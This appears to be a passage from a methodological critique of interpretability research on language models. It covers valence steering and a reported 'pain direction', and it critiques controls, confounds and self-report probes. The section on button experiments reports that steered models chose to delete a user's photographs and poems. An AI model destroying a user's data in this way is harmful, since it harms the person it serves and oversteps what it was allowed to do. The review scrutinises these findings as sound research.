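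The paper gives mixed evidence on whether the recorded peaks are signed or absolute. Venkatesh defines the patch effect as a change in the score, which has a sign, and the colours in the heatmaps run from negative to positive. But Venkatesh also calls the recorded peak a "magnitude". For bad news, larger peaks went with more negative gaps, with correlations between −0.49 and −0.68, as one would expect if the peaks were absolute sizes. However, absolute sizes should also have produced a similarly strong positive correlation for good news, and the results don't show one. *Attribution Patching* notes that researchers use both conventions, so only the code could show which one Venkatesh used.

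Venkatesh interprets the same correlations as a sign that a single layer dominates for bad news, while good news is spread over many layers. But a correlation across texts only shows whether texts with larger peaks also have larger gaps. To find out whether one layer dominates, one would have to compare the peak with the effects at other layers for the same text.

#### An explanation based on words

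Even if the peaks are real, they need not reflect two kinds of valence. Venkatesh suggests that words such as "rejected", "failed" and "denied" may be more distinctive than the words in good news, so a model can detect them early without much context. Venkatesh calls this the simpler explanation and leaves testing it against the alternative, a bias towards processing negative outcomes first, to future work.

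This explanation undermines the claim about separability. If the early signal for bad news is a response to distinctive words, then patching has found a word detector, which is one of the things the experiment was meant to exclude. Finding the pattern in three subject areas does little to rule this out, since each area has its own outcome words.

The early layers of these models may also matter for almost any task. In *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026), Venkatesh found that disabling attention in the first layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B cut its accuracy on simple facts by 97%. That can't explain why good news peaked later in the same family of models, but it is a reason to run the same patches on a property unrelated to valence.

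### Steering with good news

In the last part of the experiment, Venkatesh took activations from 50 sets at the last token in the median peak layer, and subtracted the average for neutral texts from the average for good news to get a direction. Venkatesh then scaled the direction to length one and added multiples of it to the model's activations on 50 unrelated neutral texts, such as one about borrowing a library book.

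| Model | Average change at +10 | Texts whose score rises at +10 | Texts whose score falls at −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | +4.43 | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen 1.5B | +3.07 | 100% | 82% |
| Qwen 3B | +1.13 | 92% | 84% |

The neutral texts don't contain "accepted" or any similar word, so the direction has an effect beyond the sentences that produced it. This is the study's best evidence that something inside the models can shift their replies towards warmth. It may not be valence, because good news also differs from neutral news in other ways.

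Arousal is one possible confound. If we write each text as a pair (valence, arousal), good news is (1, 1), bad news is (−1, 1) and neutral news is (0, 0). Good news minus neutral news is then (1, 1), which is as much arousal as valence. Subtracting this direction from a neutral text gives (−1, −1), which is flat as well as negative. The score counts "okay" and "noted" as negative words, so flatness alone could lower the score. Good news minus bad news would be (2, 0), with no arousal, but Venkatesh didn't use that contrast. The direction also comes from the last token, so it may favour the word "congratulations" itself.

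Venkatesh made a second direction from bad news. Its effect was weak in the two Qwen models, and in Llama the response was "strongly inverted". If "inverted" means that adding the bad-news direction made replies warmer, the result contradicts the claim that the direction carries negative valence. If it means only that the line slopes the opposite way from the good-news line, Llama behaved as expected and the only problem is the weak effect in Qwen.

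A signed maximum would help explain the weak effect in Qwen. It would have led Venkatesh to extract the bad-news direction from a layer where bad news had hardly changed the last token. The average difference there would be small and noisy, and scaling it to length one would turn it into a full-sized vector made mostly of noise.

#### The missing random direction

The paper reports no test with a random direction. Venkatesh argues that the good-news direction can't be noise because the score rose steadily with the steering strength. But a random direction can produce a steady rise too. For moderate strengths, adding $\alpha\hat v$ changes the score by about

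$$\Delta \approx \alpha\,(k\cdot\hat v),$$

where $k$ describes how sensitive the score is to each part of the activation. Unless $k\cdot\hat v$ happens to be zero, this is a straight line, and it changes sign when $\alpha$ does. What should distinguish a valence direction is that the effect is large compared with those of random directions and has the predicted sign.

The good-news direction would probably pass such a comparison at +10. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary steering with random directions rarely succeeded. The falls at −10, especially Llama's 70%, are less certain to pass. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction changed the measured outcome by about 7 and 8 percentage points at the two highest strengths, and the paper warns that a single random direction is only a limited control.

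Venkatesh's earlier work gives another reason for caution. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that changing a model's behaviour with a steering vector doesn't show that the vector represents a concept. Later layers ignore some parts of an activation, so adding those parts to a vector produces a different vector with the same effect.

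Their measurements also show that random directions can have large effects. In Qwen2.5 3B, one of the models in the valence study, steering with a sentiment vector moved the scores of all possible next words, taken together, by a distance of 67.6. Adding a random perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by a further 62.8. These distances cover the whole vocabulary, so they don't measure how much a random vector would affect the warm and flat words. But they make it unsafe to assume that it would have no effect on those words.

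### A version that would test the claim

A better experiment would start with texts in which the outcome word doesn't reveal the outcome. A crossed design can provide such texts by using each word in both good and bad news.

| Outcome word | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | The court rejected the claim against me. | The court rejected my claim. |
| Accepted | The court accepted my claim. | The court accepted the claim against me. |

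A neutral baseline could be "The court wrote to me about the claim". A model that responds only to "rejected" and "accepted" would give both sentences in a row the same sign, so neither row would flip. A model that responds only to "against me" would flip one row at most. A model that tracks the outcome should flip both, which would happen one time in 16 if the signs were set by independent coin tosses. To guard against memorised phrases, the experimenter would need many topics, including some written without "rejected" or "accepted".

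The reply score should include words of real sympathy, and the experimenter should report positive and negative words separately. The paired questions about good and bad news would also help here.

For patching, the experimenter should state the token positions and express each effect as a share of the full gap:

$$e = \frac{s(\text{patched run}) - s(\text{neutral baseline})}{s(\text{news}) - s(\text{neutral baseline})}.$$

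An $e$ of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it reproduced the whole response. For bad news the numerator and denominator are both negative, so $e$ is positive and a signed maximum no longer picks the weakest layer. Sets whose gap is close to zero would have to be left out, because dividing by a tiny number makes $e$ meaningless.

The news and the baseline should have the same number of tokens. *transformer lens.patching*, the documentation for the TransformerLens software that Venkatesh used in the earlier write-up, also recommends this. Patches should run in both directions, to test both sufficiency and necessity. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different results. If two positions each carry enough information to produce sympathy, copying either one into the neutral run will have an effect, but neutralising only one of them in the bad-news run will not.

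Choosing the peak layer on some sets and measuring its effect on others would keep chance from inflating the result. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* used 200 such splits and also patched in activations from different items. For valence, the experimenter could copy the activation from good news about a biopsy into the neutral text about the court. If the patch carries only valence, the model's output should treat the court's letter as good news and still identify a court as the sender. If the output starts to discuss a biopsy, the patch also carries topic.

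The experimenter should compute the valence direction by subtracting activations on bad news from activations on good news for some topics, then test it on other topics with other words. The controls should be many random directions that disrupt the model as much as the valence direction does, and a topic direction built from the same texts. Adding the valence direction should change the answer to "Is this good news?" more than adding any control does, without changing the answer to "What is the letter about?"

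## Does the pain direction encode a state or the topic of pain?

The problem of topic is worse for pain than for good and bad news, because a text can be about pain when nobody is in pain. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) reports a direction in 25 open models that separates pain from related negative states and responds to harm aimed at the model, but not to a user's suffering. According to a public model release, this direction marks only the topic of pain.

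If the pain direction encodes the topic of pain, its reading should be about the same for "The door crushed my thumb" and "The door crushed her thumb". If it encodes a state of the model or of the speaker, the reading should be much higher for the first sentence.

### Five kinds of pain and five controls

The core dataset has 200 short sentences, 20 for each of five kinds of pain and five controls.

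| Pain | Control |
|---|---|
| Physical injury | Fear: a threat without harm |
| Grief and loss | Negative emotion, mainly anger and disgust |
| Humiliation and exclusion | Bad events, such as decay or taxes |
| Being forced to act against one's values | Bodily sensation without pain, such as a weighted blanket |
| Lasting confusion or repeated failure | Neutral statements |

Tagliabue and colleagues wrote one version of the dataset from a rigid template and another in natural language, each in the first and third person. They ended the sentences with "I feel:" and recorded the activation at the colon. The pain direction is the difference between the mean activations for pain and controls, with the controls' main directions of variation removed.

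The direction separated pain from the controls with an AUROC of 0.93 to 1.00 for the natural sentences and 0.87 to 0.98 for the templates. Scores on held-out sentences were only slightly lower. The direction also separated pain from intense positive experiences, so arousal alone can't explain the separation. Models with 2 billion parameters did about as well as models with 72 billion, and base models did about as well as instruction-trained ones.

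Vocabulary explains much of this separation. The researchers repeated the procedure with four sets of word vectors that ignore context, averaging them over each sentence, which also discards word order. These averages scored 0.84 to 0.88 on held-out natural sentences, close to the language models' median of 0.98. The higher median shows that the language models carry some information the averages lack.

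### Injuries that do not hurt

A better test is to use sentences that describe an injury without pain. Tagliabue and colleagues wrote 100 of these, each stating that the person feels no pain. In every model, they scored lower on the pain direction than the pain sentences but higher than all the other controls. On a standardised scale, the pain sentences averaged about 0.7 to 0.9, and the sentences about injury without pain ranged from about −0.4 to 0.3.

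The direction therefore contains some information about injury, but an injury detector would not have produced such a large drop. A detector for the topic of pain should not have either, since a sentence about not feeling pain is still about pain.

A more serious alternative is that the direction encodes the word the model is about to produce. After "I feel:", models tended to complete the pain sentences with words such as "pain" and the painless ones with "nothing". Tagliabue and colleagues point out that they used the same ending for fear and sadness, whose directions behave differently. That answers the objection that the ending created the direction, but it doesn't rule out the next word as an explanation, because fear and sadness also call for different next words. When the researchers averaged over all the tokens instead, the painless injuries moved closer to the other controls. This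 makes the next word a less complete explanation, since most of those tokens come before "I feel:".

### Pain or negative valence?

Tagliabue and colleagues found that the pain direction had an average cosine of only 0.12 with a fear direction and 0.21 with a negative-emotion direction. They acknowledge that the low values partly follow from how they built it. Suppose each pain sentence contains a shared negative component $n$ and a component $p$ specific to pain, and that three of the five controls also contain $n$. The difference of means is then

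$$(n+p)-0.6\,n = 0.4\,n+p.$$

Some of the controls are negative and some aren't, so they vary along $n$, and removing their main directions of variation can also remove the remaining $0.4n$. That leaves $p$, which has a low cosine with negative emotion even if most of what the model represents about a pain sentence is that it's bad.

With neutral sentences as the only baseline, the pain direction's cosine rose to 0.58 with fear and 0.77 with negative emotion. Fear and negative emotion had a cosine of 0.66 with each other, so by this measure pain is closer to negative emotion than fear is. The original method is still useful for finding what distinguishes pain from other negative content, but its low cosines are not evidence that models represent pain and negative valence separately. Sadness, which was not among the subtracted controls, had a cosine of 0.38 with the pain direction.

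### The objection that the direction marks a topic

maxvision makes the opposing claim in its release of Qwen3.5-4B-Analgesia, a version of Qwen3.5-4B from which it removed the pain direction. According to Ferrara (2026) in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, maxvision argues that pain directions built from first- and third-person sentences are nearly the same, and that insults aimed at the model don't activate the direction. Ferrara tested both arguments on three other models, using the original sentences and method.

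| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of first- and third-person pain directions | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| First-person pain, reading above controls | 6.0 | 34.5 | 115.6 |
| Third-person pain, reading above controls | 2.9 | 17.3 | 61.3 |

The readings are in each model's own units, so they are comparable only within a column. The cosines largely support the first argument. Readings along the first-person direction also separated third-person pain from its controls with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97, so most of the direction concerns pain regardless of who has it.

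First-person pain sentences scored about twice as high on the pain direction as third-person ones. To check whether "I" and "my" could explain the gap, Ferrara tested how well the scores separated first-person from third-person sentences. The AUROC was 0.80 to 0.86 for pain sentences but only 0.58 to 0.63 for control sentences with the same pronoun difference, so the pronoun alone explains little of the gap. First-person pain also scored higher at nearly every layer when Ferrara rebuilt the direction from that layer's activations.

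The factor of two overstates the difference, however, because the direction itself comes from first-person sentences. Let $f$ and $g$ be the average differences between pain and control sentences in the first and third person, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. The readings along $f$ are

$$\lVert f\rVert \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert g\rVert\cos\theta.$$

In Qwen2.5 7B, $\cos\theta$ is 0.67, so first-person pain would read 1.5 times as high as third-person pain along the first-person direction even if $f$ and $g$ were equally long. The observed ratio of 2.0 implies that $g$ is about three-quarters as long as $f$. Along the third-person direction, the order would therefore reverse, with readings of $0.67\lVert f\rVert$ for first-person pain and $0.75\lVert f\rVert$ for third-person pain. The order also reverses in the 32-billion-parameter model, but not in Llama. This calculation is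 approximate because the two directions may have had slightly different components removed, but it shows why Ferrara's comparison needs a direction built from both kinds of sentence.

The cosines also need a baseline. Tagliabue and colleagues' pain directions from template sentences and from natural sentences had an average cosine of 0.61 across the 25 models. Rewriting the sentences in another style therefore seems to change the direction at least as much as changing who is in pain. Ferrara's pronoun comparison is better evidence that perspective matters, because a signal for topic alone would not separate "my" pain from "her" pain so much better than "my" routine from "her" routine.

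### The same insult with three targets

Tagliabue and colleagues tested how the pain direction responds to harm to the model, using 420 short conversations. In some, the user insulted, gaslit or threatened the model, and in others the user described their own grief, abuse or illness. The standardised reading averaged 0.43 for harm to the model, −0.60 for the user's suffering and −0.35 for neutral conversations. In all 25 models, the reading was higher for harm to the model than for the user's suffering, while the fear and negative-emotion directions had higher readings for the user's suffering.

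A user's migraine or broken arm had the lowest average on the pain direction of all 21 categories, below casual chat. This does not rule out a topic detector, because pain directions built from word vectors also ranked the category between 16th and 21st. Words alone could produce the low reading, without any information about whose pain it was. However, the word vectors did not reproduce the gap between harm to the model and the user's suffering, which was 1.03 in the language models and between −0.44 and 0.30 in the word vectors.

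The two groups of conversations differ in content as well as in target, since hostility is a different subject from grief. In one control, kind messages addressed to the model averaged −0.03, about 40% of the way from neutral conversations to harmful ones, so being addressed as "you" may account for a good part of the effect. In another, the user aimed the insults at themselves, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". This removed about half of the insults' rise above neutral, so the target matters even when the wording is nearly the same.

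Ferrara puts the same 20 insults and threats in three frames: the user says them to the assistant, plans to say them to a coworker, or reports that a partner said them that morning. Neutral requests in the same frames serve as the baseline. At the late layers where Ferrara first measured them, insults aimed at the assistant scored 4.1 to 9.7 standard deviations above the neutral requests, contrary to the release's second argument. But the same words scored even higher when aimed at the coworker or the user.

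The order changed with depth. Harm to the assistant scored clearly higher than both alternatives in 3 of 32 layers in Llama, 6 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B and 15 of 64 in Qwen2.5 32B, mostly in early and middle layers. At the middle layers that Tagliabue and colleagues used, it scored highest in Qwen2.5 7B and tied with harm to the coworker in the other two models. Harm to other people scored higher than harm to the assistant in most layers from the middle of each model onward.

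Lake (2026) reported in *Researchers found a ‘pain’ signal inside AI models* that Berg said the models seemed to respond strongly only to their own "pain". Ferrara's results don't support "only", but they are limited because each target had a single frame and the frames describe different situations. For example, the user who reports a partner's abuse has already suffered it, while the coworker hasn't heard the insult yet. Ferrara also didn't test Qwen3.5-4B, so the release's claim could still hold for that model.

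#### Whoever speaks next

The pain direction might track harm to whoever is about to speak, rather than harm to the assistant specifically. Salvaggio (2026) raises this possibility in *What the ‘AI Torture Chamber’ Debate Got Wrong About the Research*, and Tagliabue and colleagues tested it. They gave the assistant all the lines of each conversation and measured the activation where the user was about to reply. The activation averaged 0.46 for harm to the user and −0.52 for the assistant's own suffering, almost the same as before this change.

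Giving the next speaker another identity, such as Marie Curie or a talking teapot, also changed little, although it was often unclear whether the models had adopted the identity. When the conversations were rewritten as dialogue in a book, so that neither character was about to reply, the median gap shrank to 22% of its original size. These results fit a variable that represents harm to the next speaker, but they give no particular reason to treat that variable as the model's own state.

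### Photographs, lamps and switches

Tagliabue and colleagues next fine-tuned three Qwen2.5 models to stop answering that an AI feels no pain, then steered them along the pain direction and asked them to press one of two buttons. The first version of their paper concluded that models would harm users to relieve their own pain, but Salvaggio notes that a later revision removed that claim. With steering, the 32-billion-parameter model chose a harmless button that "relieves your pain" 56% of the time, down from 86% without it. The model also deleted a user's photographs more often when told the button would bring no relief (75%) than when told it would (55%).

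Ferrara repeated the version without relief on Qwen2.5 32B, with and without the fine-tuning. The model could delete the user's poems and photographs of their children, or press a button that either turned on a desk lamp or flipped a switch connected to nothing. The table gives the share of trials in which it chose deletion.

| Model and alternative | No steering | Pain | Sadness | Fear | Random direction |
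|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, desk lamp | 0.0% | 80.2% | 29.2% | 3.2% | 22.5% |
| Original, inert switch | 0.0% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 2.0% | 18.8% |
| Fine-tuned, desk lamp | 0.0% | 83.4% | 15.8% | 4.2% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuned, inert switch | 0.2% | 73.3% | 62.1% | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The effect looks specific to pain when the lamp is the alternative, but pain and sadness are indistinguishable in the original model when the switch is the alternative. Either comparison alone would have led an experimenter to the wrong general conclusion.

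The reason is that a choice between two buttons depends on both of them. Suppose the model gives each option a score $s$, so that

$$\log\frac{P(\text{photographs})}{P(\text{alternative})}=s(\text{photographs})-s(\text{alternative}).$$

In the original model under pain steering, the log-odds of deleting the photographs are 1.40 when the alternative is the lamp and 0.25 when it is the switch. Deletion has the same score in both cases, so the switch must score 1.15 higher than the lamp. Under sadness steering, the log-odds are −0.89 and 0.24, so the lamp scores about 1.1 higher than the switch. On this simple scoring model, pain and sadness make deletion about equally attractive relative to doing nothing, but affect the lamp differently. Tagliabue and colleagues found that pain steering made their model choose the lamp less often than it did without steering.

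The two directions therefore have different effects, but the difference may have more to do with ordinary helpful actions than with harm. Another comparison reduces this problem by having the model choose between deleting the photographs and deleting the user's spam folder. The fine-tuned model deleted the photographs in 94% of trials under pain steering, 61% under sadness steering and 19% under steering with a random direction. Pain still had the larger effect, but sadness produced much of the same increase.

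#### Button order

The order of the buttons can also create an apparent preference. In Ferrara's version with promised relief, the original 32-billion-parameter model under pain steering deleted the photographs in 92.1% of trials when that button came first and 15.8% when it came second, an average of 54.0%. A model that always pressed the first button would average 50%, so most of this result could come from a preference for the first option. The rates of 56.2% and 55.9% against the inert switch could come from a similar split. Order alone can't explain the 80.2% rate against the lamp, because each button came first in half the trials.

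The unsteered model never deleted photographs, though a bias towards the first button would have made it do so in some trials. Steering must therefore have introduced the bias or released a latent one. This happened only within a narrow range of steering strengths. At half the usual strength, most choices in the fine-tuned model stayed close to those without steering, and at one and a half times the usual strength, the effect of button order on deletion reversed.

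#### What the choices reveal

Tagliabue and colleagues tested 100 random directions of the same length as the pain direction on four choices without promised relief. No more than 5 matched the pain direction on any choice, so the effect is not just a result of adding a large vector. But when they asked which button would be "better" to press and which "worse", the steered model named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. It never called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse. Steering seems to draw the model towards the description of harm whichever question is asked, which a changed preference would not do.

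That pattern is compatible with a broad version of the topic account. A vector that represents the topics of loss and hurt might make the option about loss more prominent. Simply matching the word "pain" wouldn't explain the pattern, because steering made the model avoid the button that offered free pain relief. A button that displays an encyclopedia article about grief would help test the broad topic account, since the article has the right topic but does no harm.

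There is also little evidence that models use the direction this way in ordinary conversations. Tagliabue and colleagues replaced steering with 140 conversations in which a user mistreated the model. Such conversations raise the reading along the direction, but the model never chose deletion in 560 trials. Removing the direction from the weights left replies to hostile messages essentially unchanged in 24 of 25 models, although those replies showed little distress to begin with, so removal could not have reduced it much.

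### Decodable but not reported

If the direction produces a state, the model might be able to name it. Ferrara added the pain direction while models answered neutral questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. The possible answers were pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotional character, and nothing. As a control, the models answered the same question after reading the same steered text without the vector.

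The models almost never named pain. Across three wordings and four doses, Qwen2.5 32B never named it in 2,880 steered trials, with or without fine-tuning. Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials under one wording at the highest dose, and in 3 of 120 from the text alone. The result changed little when the steering stayed on during the question and answer. At about the dose Tagliabue and colleagues used, no model named pain in more than 1.9% of trials.

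A linear probe just before the answer distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% from the altered text alone. Ferrara also trained small additions to the models to report the condition, using transcripts worded identically in every condition. The additions identified the condition correctly on every held-out task for the emotions they had learned.

These successes show that information about the injected vector reaches the point where the model answers, but not that the model is in pain or even recognises the vector as pain. The experimenter adds a different vector in each condition, so a probe can succeed by telling vectors apart, and the probes also distinguished random directions. The trained reporters seem to have learned something similar. When Ferrara left sadness out of training, the reporter for Qwen2.5 7B labelled sadness "pain" in every trial,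 and Llama's did so in 60% to 80%.

Reports of pain would not have shown that the direction encodes a state, either. At the highest dose, with steering still on, Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports about itself and in 38.3% of its judgements of neutral passages supposedly written by someone else. The vector had affected whatever the model said about emotion, so its reports about itself gave no extra information. Self-report is therefore a poor criterion, because a model can say "pain" without reporting on itself and can also act under the influence of the pain direction without reporting pain. In the button experiments, Qwen2.5 32B without fine-tuning did not name pain after any of the 373 harmful choices it made under pain steering.

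### Is it pain at all?

A pure topic account can't explain why an injury that doesn't hurt reads much lower, or why an insult reads lower when the user directs it at themselves. The direction may still partly encode the topic, because first- and third-person pain share most of their direction, and harm to others reads at least as high in most late layers. The results are also consistent with models representing pain with some regard to perspective. The claim that the direction is the model's own pain has much less support, since the reading can follow the next speaker and the steered model doesn't seek relief.

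Both accounts also depend on "pain" being the right name for the direction. When Tagliabue and colleagues added it to neutral prompts, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer, the outputs of all 25 models moved from vague discomfort to statements about being worthless, unloved or a failure. The outputs rarely mentioned the body. "Pain" or "hurt" appeared in 9.9% of texts from instruction-trained models and 0.8% of those from base models. In Ferrara's smaller test on Llama, none of the completions contained a word for physical pain, and at higher doses nearly all contained words such as "guilty" or "stupid".

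If the direction mainly represents low self-worth, that would help explain why insults raise the reading and a kidney stone doesn't, and why models don't choose the label "pain" when offered it. Researchers could test this by comparing a sentence about pain without worthlessness, such as "My leg is broken and I'm proud of how I coped", with one about worthlessness without pain, such as "Nothing hurts, but I'm no use to anyone". They could also add "worthless" to Ferrara's list of possible answers. "Pain direction" would be the wrong name if the second sentence produced a higher reading than the first and models chose "worthless" more often than their text could explain.
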